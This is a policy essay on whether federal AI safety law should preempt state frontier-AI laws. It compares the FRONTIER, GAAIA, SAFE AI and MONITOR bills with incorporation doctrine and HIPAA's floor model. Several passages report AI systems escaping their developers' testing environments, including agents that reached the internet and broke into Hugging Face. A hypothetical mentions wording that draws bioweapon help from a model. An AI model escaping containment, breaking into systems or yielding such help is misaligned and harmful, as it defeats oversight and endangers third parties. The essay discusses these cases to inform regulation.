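The Court's protection of rights against the states has sometimes shrunk. Black saw *Betts* as a retreat from *Powell*, and *Gideon* later overruled *Betts*. The Court has never declared that an incorporated right no longer binds the states, but it can weaken the right itself. In 1964 it applied the Fourth Amendment's warrant requirement to the states, along with a strict test for warrants based on informants' tips. In 1983 it replaced that test with a looser one. Because *Malloy* had given incorporated rights the same content against the state and federal governments,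 the change lowered the minimum standard for both state and federal police.

In many of these cases the Court required what most states already did. Every state provided counsel in capital cases before *Powell*, and 45 of 50 did so in felony cases before *Gideon*. By the time of *Timbs*, all fifty state constitutions banned excessive fines. Gideon's lawyers described the Court's task as bringing a few "stragglers" into line. The test partly explains this pattern, since judges who ask what is fundamental to American justice will naturally look at what American states do. There are exceptions. Only about half the states excluded illegally seized evidence when the Court made them all do so in 1961, and the Court still has not applied the right to a civil jury to the states, despite that right's long and wide acceptance. Still, most states had usually tried a rule before it became a national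 minimum. By contrast, only three states have enacted frontier AI laws, and two of those laws have not yet taken effect.

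## The case for one national rule that replaces state laws

Some policymakers want Congress to set a ceiling, so that AI developers follow one set of safety rules and no state can add to them. The main supporters of this position are the Trump White House, Senator Ted Cruz and Representative Jay Obernolte. Cruz, a Texas Republican, chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. Obernolte, a California Republican, drafted the leading House bills with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Parts of the industry have similar complaints about state law. The Business Software Alliance, for example, opposed California's two audit bills partly because they could make regulation more fragmented.

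### One training run, fifty legislatures

A company trains a frontier model once and then offers the same model in every state. It can adapt some things to local law, for instance by switching off a feature for users in Illinois, but it can't train or safety-test the model differently for each state. If states set different rules for training and testing, the company will in practice follow the strictest ones everywhere.

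The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress, would bar states from regulating AI development on the grounds that it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications". In their Bloomberg Government op-ed, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan credit the states with serious work, but argue that the risks cross state lines when developers build a system in one state and people use it in all fifty.

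One large state can also end up making policy for the rest. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* endorses President Trump's complaint about "lowest common denominator" regulation, which the think tank attributes mainly to California and New York. California, New York and Illinois elect 95 of the 435 members of the U.S. House, but their rules shape the models people use in the other 47 states. Those people have no vote in the three states' legislatures, and Congress is the only legislature that voters in all 50 states elect.

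Advocates also say that state laws burden small companies most. Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), warns of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that start-ups would find especially hard to comply with. This argument is weak against the three frontier laws, because their heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It is stronger against some other state laws, such as California's AB 2013, which requires developers of any size to post summaries of their training data. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide to GAAIA, gives AB 2013's reach to smaller developers as a reason to displace it and concentrate disclosure duties on the largest ones.

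The argument from expertise is harder for the states to answer. Finding out whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge and people with clearance to use it. The federal government has both in its national laboratories and intelligence agencies, but the offices that receive the states' incident reports, California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's Department of Financial Services, do not. GAAIA would give the lead to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, and have it work with the defense, energy and intelligence agencies. Trahan's office puts CAISI's current appropriation at $15 million. GAAIA would authorize $100 million a year, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

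This is a good reason for the federal government to test models, but a weaker reason to stop states from making a company publish its safety plan or report an accident, since neither requires a security clearance.

Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, adds an argument about competition with China. She warns in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) that fifty different state laws would cause the United States to fall behind. Neither she nor the White House estimates how much the state laws cost or how much they slow anyone down. The largest developers have been complying with SB 53 since January 2026, so researchers could now measure this.

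### From a moratorium to a trade

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. Cruz promoted a version in the Senate that tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Neither version included federal safety rules to replace the state ones. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, offered an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate adopted it 99–1 on July 1.

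Trump then acted on his own authority. His December order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and deny some broadband funds to the states that had them. He also directed two White House advisers to draft a bill preempting state laws that conflicted with the administration's policy. The bill was to exempt state laws on child safety, on AI data centers (apart from general permitting reforms) and on a state's own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the bill, so the order still allows the task force to sue over laws on those subjects.

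The order imposed no duties on AI developers. It came closest when it directed the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on a national reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws.

The White House framework, released on March 20, 2026, was more specific about which powers states would keep. They could still enforce general laws against fraud and harm to consumers and children, decide where data centers go, and set rules for their own use of AI. They could not regulate AI development or penalize a developer for someone else's unlawful use of its model. The framework recommended that Congress not create a new federal rulemaking body. On frontier models, it recommended only that national security agencies be able to understand what the models can do and plan for any concerns, in consultation with developers.

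Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, objected that the White House wanted to eliminate state laws "without setting even minimally acceptable federal guardrails", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. On the day the framework came out, Beyer and other House Democrats introduced a bill to protect the states' power to legislate. Blackburn, who had led the effort against the moratorium, released her own draft the same day. She called for "one federal rulebook for AI", but her draft would impose a duty of care on developers and let private plaintiffs sue them over defective designs.

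GAAIA followed on June 4 and offered federal safety rules in exchange for preemption. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents to CAISI, and hire federally licensed assessors. Whistleblowers who suffered retaliation could recover double back pay. States would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models specifically. DLA Piper concluded that this could displace all three state frontier laws. Trahan's office instead says GAAIA would "federalize" them, because their main requirements would become national.

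That description fits the frontier laws better than it fits some of the others. GAAIA would also displace AB 2013 and part of another California law, SB 942, which requires large AI services to watermark the images, audio and video they generate. Voluntary federal standards would replace the watermarking requirement.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* pointed out that the draft would not have given any federal agency the power to stop a company from releasing a model. Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill that gave the Commerce Department this power.

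The proposals have asked progressively more of developers:

| Proposal | State laws displaced | Federal duties on frontier developers | Duration of preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws regulating AI | None | Ten years |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws on AI development and other laws that impose "undue burdens" | None specific to catastrophic risk | No end date |
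| GAAIA, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating model development | Safety frameworks, incident reports, licensed assessors, whistleblower protection | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports concerning catastrophic risk | Much the same, without whistleblower protection but with emergency orders | No end date |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Laws on certain risks, such as AI-designed weapons | A duty of care, and possibly a federal power to block releases | Not announced |

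### The FRONTIER Act's duties

Obernolte introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, with Trahan and four other members, two from each party. It is the most detailed proposal that supporters of a single national rule have made.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same computing threshold as the states, 10^26 operations, and then sorts developers by revenue and spending over the previous three years. Each tier also carries the duties of the one above it in this table:

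| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor yearly; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a licensed independent verification organization for continuing assessment |

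The spending test would cover a company that has spent billions on training but has sold little so far. The states' heavier duties would not apply to that company because they depend on revenue alone. In the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, also defends the test as a way to spare start-ups.

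The bill is stricter than the state laws in several ways. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whereas the states mostly let each company decide what its framework requires. The theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. When the sponsors introduced the bill, Houchin cited that week's news that an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment. Such an escape could go unreported under all three state laws if nobody was hurt, but the FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report within 72 hours.

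The yearly audit closely follows Illinois's and checks whether a developer has kept to its own framework. The independent verification organization would have the harder job of judging whether the framework is good enough, which the bill defines as whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The state laws have no such standard. However, an assessor could approve a very dangerous model if its expected benefits were large enough, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate either the benefits or the risk.

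At least every six months, the assessing organization would send its findings and any recommended corrections to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it planned to do, and the assessor would have another seven to give an opinion on whether the plan was adequate. The Under Secretary would receive that opinion within 30 days after the developer received the findings. A developer that skipped one of these steps could face a fine, but the bill sets no specific penalty for rejecting the assessor's advice. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

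Fines for breaking the transparency and assessment rules could reach $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. A developer that reported an incident ten days late could owe up to $10 million. New York caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. The federal fines would also apply to smaller frontier developers, which the states' million-dollar penalties do not cover.

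### Emergency orders, state enforcement and the assessors' immunity

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary served a provisional order on March 1, 2027, the developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. The order would lapse by April 15 unless the Secretary had replaced it with a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed.

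Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could set it aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The section would also benefit developers, because federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through this section.

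State attorneys general could still help enforce the federal rules. Those who opted in would receive incident and assessment reports and could sue developers for fines and injunctions, though not to enforce an emergency order. They would normally have to notify the U.S. attorney general before suing. If the Justice Department sued over the same violations, the state could not start its own case and would have to pause any case already under way.

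The bill would make a licensed assessor immune, under both federal and state law, from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception is a federal lawsuit for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An assessor that had followed the federal rules could not lose such a case. If a model caused $2 billion in property damage without injuring anyone, the property's owners could recover nothing from the assessor that had approved the model, even if the assessor had acted in bad faith.

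The bill probably includes the immunity because few firms would take the work if a single mistake could bankrupt them. But fear of being sued also helps keep assessors careful, and the bill would rely mainly on the threat of losing a license instead. The bill gives developers no comparable immunity.

### What the FRONTIER Act would take from the states

Section 9 says that no state or local government may "adopt or enforce any law, regulation, order, or other requirement" in a covered subject area if it "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers". There are three such areas:

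- what developers disclose about catastrophic risk, including their policies and test results;
- audits and other outside assessments of how developers manage that risk;
- developers' reports to governments about safety and security incidents.

States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, protect minors, and control their own agencies' use of it. The bill's use of the word "new" is puzzling. A state might argue that the duties it already imposes are not new, but that reading would leave SB 53 in force, which the sponsors clearly do not intend.

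This clause is narrower than GAAIA's. It would probably not preempt AB 2013, the state law that best supports the argument about small companies, because summaries of training data generally have little to do with catastrophic risk. California's and Illinois's rules against retaliation would probably also remain in force, because neither the federal duties nor the list of covered subjects includes whistleblower protection.

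The preemption clause would take effect as soon as the bill became law, before the federal duties meant to replace state ones. Large developers would have up to a year to publish a federal framework, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the incident reporting system. In the meantime, California could no longer enforce duties that have been in effect since January 2026. Congress could fix this by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin.

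### The Senate talks

The Senate has been working on a separate bill. In *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, Rozen (2026) described talks among Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their proposal would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. States could not enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. Cruz wrote on X that the legislation would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats".

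This is very different from the moratorium Cruz supported a year earlier. A power to block releases would restrain developers more than anything in the three states' laws.

The negotiators had trouble agreeing on the details. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) identified control of the safety tests as the main dispute and noted that the negotiators had published no text. Cruz had canceled a committee session on the subject before the August recess. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) still called the Senate bill the most likely route to legislation in 2026.

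*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill by September 29. Cruz said that without bipartisan agreement, the committee could take up a bill only in the session after the November election. That session must end by January 3, 2027, when this Congress ends and its unpassed bills expire.

Trump's position is also uncertain. Thune said the president was "not really dug in" against guardrails, according to *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (Kight, 2026). Still, a new official who could write rules and halt models would be hard to reconcile with the White House's advice in March against a new rulemaking body.

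### Would a ceiling freeze the rules?

AI changes faster than Congress updates laws. If federal limits turned out to be too weak, states could not pass stricter ones, and the country might be stuck with rules written for earlier models. Supporters of a single standard have three replies.

GAAIA's preemption would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office argues that this would force Congress to stay engaged. It probably would, because companies that wanted to keep preemption would have to ask for a renewal, and members who wanted stronger federal duties could demand them in exchange. But three years is a long time in AI, and the FRONTIER Act dropped the expiry date.

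The better defense of the FRONTIER Act is that it allows rulemaking. The Under Secretary would review the requirements for safety frameworks every year and could tighten them without a new statute. Assessors would have to keep their methods current or lose their licenses. The Secretary could also use emergency powers to address dangers that nobody had foreseen when Congress passed the law. An agency that used these powers well could move faster than most state legislatures, some of which meet for only a few months a year.

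But the bill lets the Under Secretary only raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds, which could release companies from the rules but never bring new ones in. As training methods improve, developers will be able to build equally dangerous models with less computing power. A model trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations would fall outside the federal duties, yet section 9 would still stop states from requiring its developer to report accidents, because the section covers AI developers of every size. The objection is right on this point, and the sponsors could address it by letting the Under Secretary lower the thresholds too.

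Finally, Trahan's office argues that joint enforcement would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure", because state attorneys general could also sue under the federal law. This would help if the Justice Department ignored a violation. It would help less if the department brought a weak case and settled it, since the state's case would have to wait and might never resume. Joint enforcement also would not let a state do anything about outdated rules.

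### What this side can take from incorporation

None of the main advocates appears to have compared a national AI rule with incorporation. The executive order, the White House framework, and Obernolte and Trahan's op-ed do not include the comparison, though the two representatives come close to it when they write that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough."

Gideon's lawyers could have complained that a defendant's protection depended on geography, since a poor man accused of a felony got a lawyer in Minnesota but not usually in Florida. Supporters of a national AI rule can make the same argument about protection from a catastrophe. They can also cite *McDonald*, where Justice Alito was not persuaded that the value of local experiments justified letting a fundamental right vary from place to place.

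But the complaint about zip codes is in tension with this side's main argument. If developers follow the strictest state's rules everywhere because they train each model only once, people in Ohio already get much of the benefit of California's law. The difference between states would then be smaller than it was for Gideon, who got no benefit from Minnesota's more generous rules. A federal statute would still give Ohioans a government of their own that could enforce the rules.

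Incorporation also supports only part of the case for replacing state laws. *Gideon* required every state to provide a lawyer in felony cases and left states free to provide one in minor cases too. The decision therefore supports a national rule where a state has none. To justify barring California from doing more, advocates have to rely on the practical argument that a developer cannot train a different model for each state.

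## The case for a federal minimum that states may exceed

A federal minimum for AI would take the same form as the rule in *Gideon*. Every frontier developer would have to meet it, and any state could require more. On November 19, 2026, members of the House published two plans of this kind.

Lori Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act, which would displace weaker state standards and keep stronger ones. The version she introduced with Jay Obernolte in July would have barred states from adding duties on the same subjects. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs (a California Democrat) and Celeste Maloy (a Utah Republican) released an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence). Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs,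 Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Advocacy groups had been asking for a federal minimum for months. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained in June that GAAIA would turn the floor the states had built into a federal ceiling, Roll Call reported. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders asking for a strong federal floor that states could build on. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and for binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies.

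### The bills and their texts

The proposals are at different stages. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan published a section-by-section summary of her revised bill on November 19 and said the full text would follow, and that the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released a discussion draft on December 2. That week Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a third bill, the MONITOR Act.

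Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
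|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Schiff |
| Who would evaluate models | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organizations |
| How the government could stop a model | By ordering the developer to pause or correct it | By blocking its release | By refusing the approval that a release would require |
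| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, describes her changes to the July bill. Independent evaluators would get embedded access to the largest AI companies. Developers would have to report near misses as well as critical safety incidents. The government could order specific corrections, or pause a model, if a developer failed to adequately mitigate catastrophic risk. The July bill set a higher bar, letting the Secretary of Commerce step in only when the risk was imminent.

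The revised FRONTIER Act still contains no binding federal safety standards, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three. They rate the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Under that bill, models would have to meet government standards, and government evaluators would test them before any deployment, even internal. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gained new capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

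Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. A ceiling with the same delay would be worse, because it could end state duties long before the federal ones began. With a floor, California, New York and Illinois could keep enforcing their laws in the meantime.

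### After the November elections

Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November and take control in January 2027. Until then, anyone who wanted a federal safety law needed a Republican Congress to pass it, and usually had to accept preemption in return. Trahan writes that the requirements in the July bill "once felt like the best we could hope for" from such a Congress.

Trahan had also been under pressure from her own side. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that more than 200 state legislators, 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, wrote to Congress on June 16 demanding that it remove preemption from her plan with Obernolte. Axios also predicted that if Democrats retook the House, the party's own framework would probably replace the bipartisan deal as the main route to a federal law. So far that looks roughly right. Obernolte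 has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

The elections made a ceiling much harder to pass, but a floor will still be difficult. Supporters will need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and either President Trump's signature or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. The White House framework of March 2026 would have barred states from regulating AI development at all. Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three bills. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), an article in Lawfare, predicts that the patchwork of state laws will outlast the midterms and says a federal standard could follow.

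The administration has moved closer to these bills on the substance of safety rules. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. They also describe the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as formalizing what the administration already does. A president could accept these safety rules and still veto a bill because it leaves state laws in place.

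Trahan reads the results as a mandate for AI rules. She cites more than 40 local measures on data centers in ten states, nearly all of which voters decided in favor of limits, and exit polls in which voters called AI and data centers a major factor in their choice for Congress. This is decent evidence that voters distrust the industry but poor evidence of what they think about preemption, since a person can vote against a nearby data center without having any view on whether California should be able to set a stricter reporting deadline than the federal one.

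### Why let states go further

People in the 47 states without a frontier law get some benefit from California's, but they would have no say if California repealed it. Other protections do not reach them at all. If a runaway AI agent damaged an Ohio company's computers, the SAFE AI Act would make the developer liable. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois offer that company nothing comparable, because only the attorneys general can collect penalties under them.

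A federal minimum would solve both problems even if states could not exceed it. Carson stresses speed as a reason to let them. Three states enacted frontier laws within ten months, while Congress enacted none. Those laws still do not require a report when a model escapes its developer's control without hurting anyone, but if states could exceed the federal minimum, each legislature could close that gap in its next session. The July FRONTIER Act would have closed it nationally, but section 9 of that bill would have left states unable to fix any gap later found in the federal definition.

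States may soon want to exceed a federal minimum. Trahan writes that New York's governor wants to build on the RAISE Act and that legislators in Massachusetts are asking how far they can go.

A floor would also let the federal government and the states each enforce their own laws. Under the July bill, a state's case would have had to wait for the Justice Department's. With a floor, New York could enforce the RAISE Act without waiting. If the Justice Department settled with a developer for $50,000, New York could still seek up to $1 million for a first violation of its own law. The developer might then pay twice for one late report, which seems harsh, but Congress could require courts to subtract one penalty from the other.

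Finally, a floor limits the harm from a weak federal law. If Congress sets the floor too low, California, New York and Illinois can still keep their stricter laws. The September letter makes this point when it warns against eliminating strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards". But people in the other 47 states would have only the weak federal law and any protection that spilled over from the stricter states.

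### Deciding which rule is stronger

A federal minimum works only if someone can tell which of two rules is stricter. That is easy with a minimum wage, because $15 is more than $10, but a safety law contains dozens of duties, and a state may be stricter than Congress on some and looser on others.

In the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), Congress called for federal privacy rules for medical records but kept any conflicting state law that was "more stringent". The Department of Health and Human Services then had to define that phrase by regulation, in 45 CFR 160.202 and 160.203.

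Under that regulation, a hospital starts by asking whether the state law is "contrary" to the federal rule. It is contrary if the hospital could not obey both, or if the state law would obstruct what the federal law is for. If it is not contrary, the hospital simply obeys both. If it is, the federal rule prevails unless an exception applies, and one exception covers state privacy laws that are more stringent. A state law qualifies if it does any of the following:

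- restricts a use or disclosure of records that the federal rule would allow, other than disclosure to the patient or to federal officials checking compliance;
- gives patients greater rights to see or correct their own records;
- gives patients more information about how others use their records and what rights they have;
- makes the patient's consent narrower, shorter-lived or less coerced;
- requires more detailed records of disclosures, or requires hospitals to keep them longer;
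- gives the patient greater privacy protection in some other way.

For example, the federal rule gives a hospital 30 days to answer a patient's request for records. California requires copies within 15 days, and that deadline stands because it gives patients a greater right of access. Florida required nursing homes to release a dead resident's records on request to a spouse, among others. In *OPIS Management Resources v. Secretary, Florida Agency for Health Care Administration* (2013), a federal appeals court held that federal law preempted the Florida law because the state law protected residents' records less than the federal rule did.

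The definition is workable because it always protects the same person, the patient. A state law is stricter if it gives outsiders less information or the patient more. Applied to every state law, this test would give some foolish results. For example, a law that makes doctors report measles would fail because it forces them to disclose medical information. The regulation therefore exempts state laws on reporting disease, injury, child abuse, births and deaths from the comparison.

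Nobody certifies in advance that a state law is more stringent than the federal rule. The department can grant certain other exceptions on request, but a hospital has to decide for itself whether this one applies, and a court may later disagree. State agencies and hospital associations have therefore published long charts that compare their states' laws with the federal rule, provision by provision.

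### One incident and four deadlines

An AI statute could borrow this method. Congress might define a state reporting duty as more stringent if it requires an earlier report, a fuller report, or reports on more kinds of incident. Suppose Congress adopts that definition and a 72-hour deadline, the figure in the July FRONTIER Act, and another state enacts a 24-hour deadline.

At noon on Monday, June 5, 2028, a developer discovers that it lost control of a model over the weekend and that someone was injured as a result. The danger has passed, so the states' special deadline for emergencies does not apply.

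| Rule | Report due | Compared with the federal minimum |
|---|---|---|
| The hypothetical state, 24 hours | Noon on Tuesday, June 6 | Stronger, so it stays in force |
| Federal law, 72 hours | Noon on Thursday, June 8 | |
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | Noon on Thursday, June 8 | Equal |
| California, 15 days | June 20 | Weaker |

The developer would have to finish a report by Tuesday for the strictest state, and it would probably send the same report to everyone else that day.

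A federal "floor" could affect California's weaker fifteen-day reporting rule in three ways, depending on small differences in wording. If the federal statute voided every weaker state rule, the developer would no longer have to report to California, and the state where many of these companies are based would learn of the incident only if federal officials passed the report on. Under the health-privacy approach, California's rule would probably survive, because a developer can report to the federal government within 72 hours and to California within fifteen days, so the two duties are not contrary. Congress could also override only the deadline, so that California still got its report but got it within 72 hours.

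The federal statute would also need to expressly preserve state rules that match its own, such as the deadlines in New York and Illinois. If it preserved only stronger state rules, a court could read it as displacing identical ones, and states could then no longer enforce the rules on which they and Congress agree.

Now suppose that people's lives are still in danger on Monday. California, New York and Illinois would all require a report within 24 hours. If the federal deadline were 72 hours for every incident, California's law would be weaker than the federal one for ordinary incidents and stronger for emergencies. A judge who had to compare the two statutes as wholes would have no clear way to decide which was stricter. The health-privacy regulation avoids this problem by comparing individual provisions, and an AI statute should do the same.

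### A case with no stronger rule

With deadlines, everyone agrees that sooner is stricter. There is no such agreement about secrecy.

Suppose an auditor finds that wording requests in a certain way gets a model to give expert help with a biological weapon. Suppose also that one state requires the developer to announce within 30 days that the weakness exists, so that rival companies can check their own models and health officials can prepare, while federal law requires everyone involved to keep it secret until the developer has fixed it. If the weakness is still not fixed on day 30, the developer cannot obey both laws. Redaction, which Illinois uses for its audit reports, would keep the dangerous wording out of the announcement, but federal law would still forbid announcing that the weakness exists.

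The state's law gives the public more information and the developer a stronger reason to fix the problem quickly, while the federal law gives attackers less information to use. Both are meant to prevent the same catastrophe, and which does so better may depend on how long the fix takes and how many people have already found the trick. Copying the health-privacy definition would not help, because that definition is based on the patient's interest, and here the public has an interest in what each law provides.

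Congress would have to define which state requirements count as stronger than the federal minimum. It could provide, for instance, that requiring more disclosure to government always counts as stronger, and that requiring more disclosure to the public does too, except for hazardous details that a named federal official has ordered withheld for a limited time. That exception would be a small limit on what states could require, and I do not see how a federal minimum could do without one.

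Who applies the test also matters. A Commerce Department that disliked state regulation could find every state law weaker than the federal one. Illinois's statute lets a state agency decide whether a federal law is an adequate substitute, which creates a temptation to find federal laws inadequate. Courts are more neutral, but a developer with 72 hours to file a report cannot wait for a ruling. The best arrangement is probably for the federal agency to publish its comparisons in advance, like the hospital charts for health privacy, and for courts to review them without deferring to the agency.

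### The patchwork would remain

Supporters of a ceiling object that a floor would not resolve their main complaint. A developer would still have to follow a federal law and three state laws, and the strictest state would in practice set the rules for the whole country. Lawfare published a version of this argument when California was considering SB 1047, a broader safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

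Defenders of a floor can concede most of this and still reply that the burden is modest, because current state laws do not conflict with one another. A demanding federal minimum would also give other states less reason to legislate, although they might still do so. Trahan adds that California is still home to many of the world's top AI companies after almost a year of SB 53. That shows the law is not ruinous, but it is weak evidence about the law's cost, because it is unclear that a company could escape the law by moving its offices if it still served Californians.

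Congress could also keep the states' stricter duties and standardize the paperwork. A developer would file one report on a federal form by the earliest applicable deadline, and a federal office would forward it to the states.

None of this helps when the state rule concerns training itself. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how quickly a developer's models gain capabilities. If that limit were only a floor, a single state could set a stricter limit, which a developer would have to follow everywhere. Some people who fear advanced AI would welcome that result, but it would let one state legislature decide a question of national importance for everyone. Someone could consistently support floors for reporting and audits and still want one national rule on the pace of training.

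A federal floor would also be difficult politically because, unlike GAAIA, it would give companies federal duties without relieving them of state ones. A legislator who sees the patchwork of state laws as the main problem therefore has little reason to vote for it.

### The likeness to incorporation

Trahan's article, the announcement of the SAFE AI Act and the coalition's letter argue for a federal floor by citing recent AI incidents, public opinion and distrust of AI companies. None of the main advocates appears to have compared such a floor with incorporation.

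Supporters of a federal minimum could use the comparison with incorporation, which fits their proposal better than it fits a federal ceiling. An incorporated right binds every state, and each state may protect more through its own constitution or statutes. *Gideon* took nothing away from the states that already provided lawyers, which helps explain why 22 of them could ask for a national rule. California, New York and Illinois would be in a similar position if Congress set a minimum for AI safety.

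The comparison is less helpful for deciding whether a state law exceeds the federal minimum. The right to counsel belongs to the accused, so a state that provides lawyers in more cases, or earlier, clearly exceeds the minimum. Courts have a harder time when rights belong to different people, as when a newspaper wants to report on a trial and the defendant fears the coverage will sway the jury. An AI safety law protects the public, which needs both to hear about a dangerous model and to keep its weaknesses from attackers. *Gideon* doesn't show how to rank a law that serves one of those needs against a law that serves the other.

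## The case for leaving the states free until a federal replacement works

Congress has argued about state AI laws since 2025 without passing a safety law of its own, and its current bills may not survive a filibuster. People who want to leave the states alone base their case on that record. Some oppose preemption altogether. Others would accept one-to-one preemption, in which a state duty ends once a federal duty does the same job. Both groups objected to GAAIA.

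### A second line of enforcement

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a former Democratic congressman, called GAAIA's preemption of state law a "generational mistake". Roll Call quoted his argument that state lawmakers had spent two decades as "a backstop for tech accountability" while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, liked the draft's focus on loss of control but thought a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". More than 200 state legislators, from both parties in nearly equal numbers, also wrote to Congress that month to object.

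State attorneys general distrust Congress for similar reasons. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta warned against giving Congress exclusive authority over AI because of its gridlock on data protection. Congress has debated a general privacy law for years, and about twenty states have meanwhile passed their own.

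In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), and California sued the company.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's AI safety law, SB 53, which counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is hurt, did not cover the attack. State officials said the attack fell short of the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

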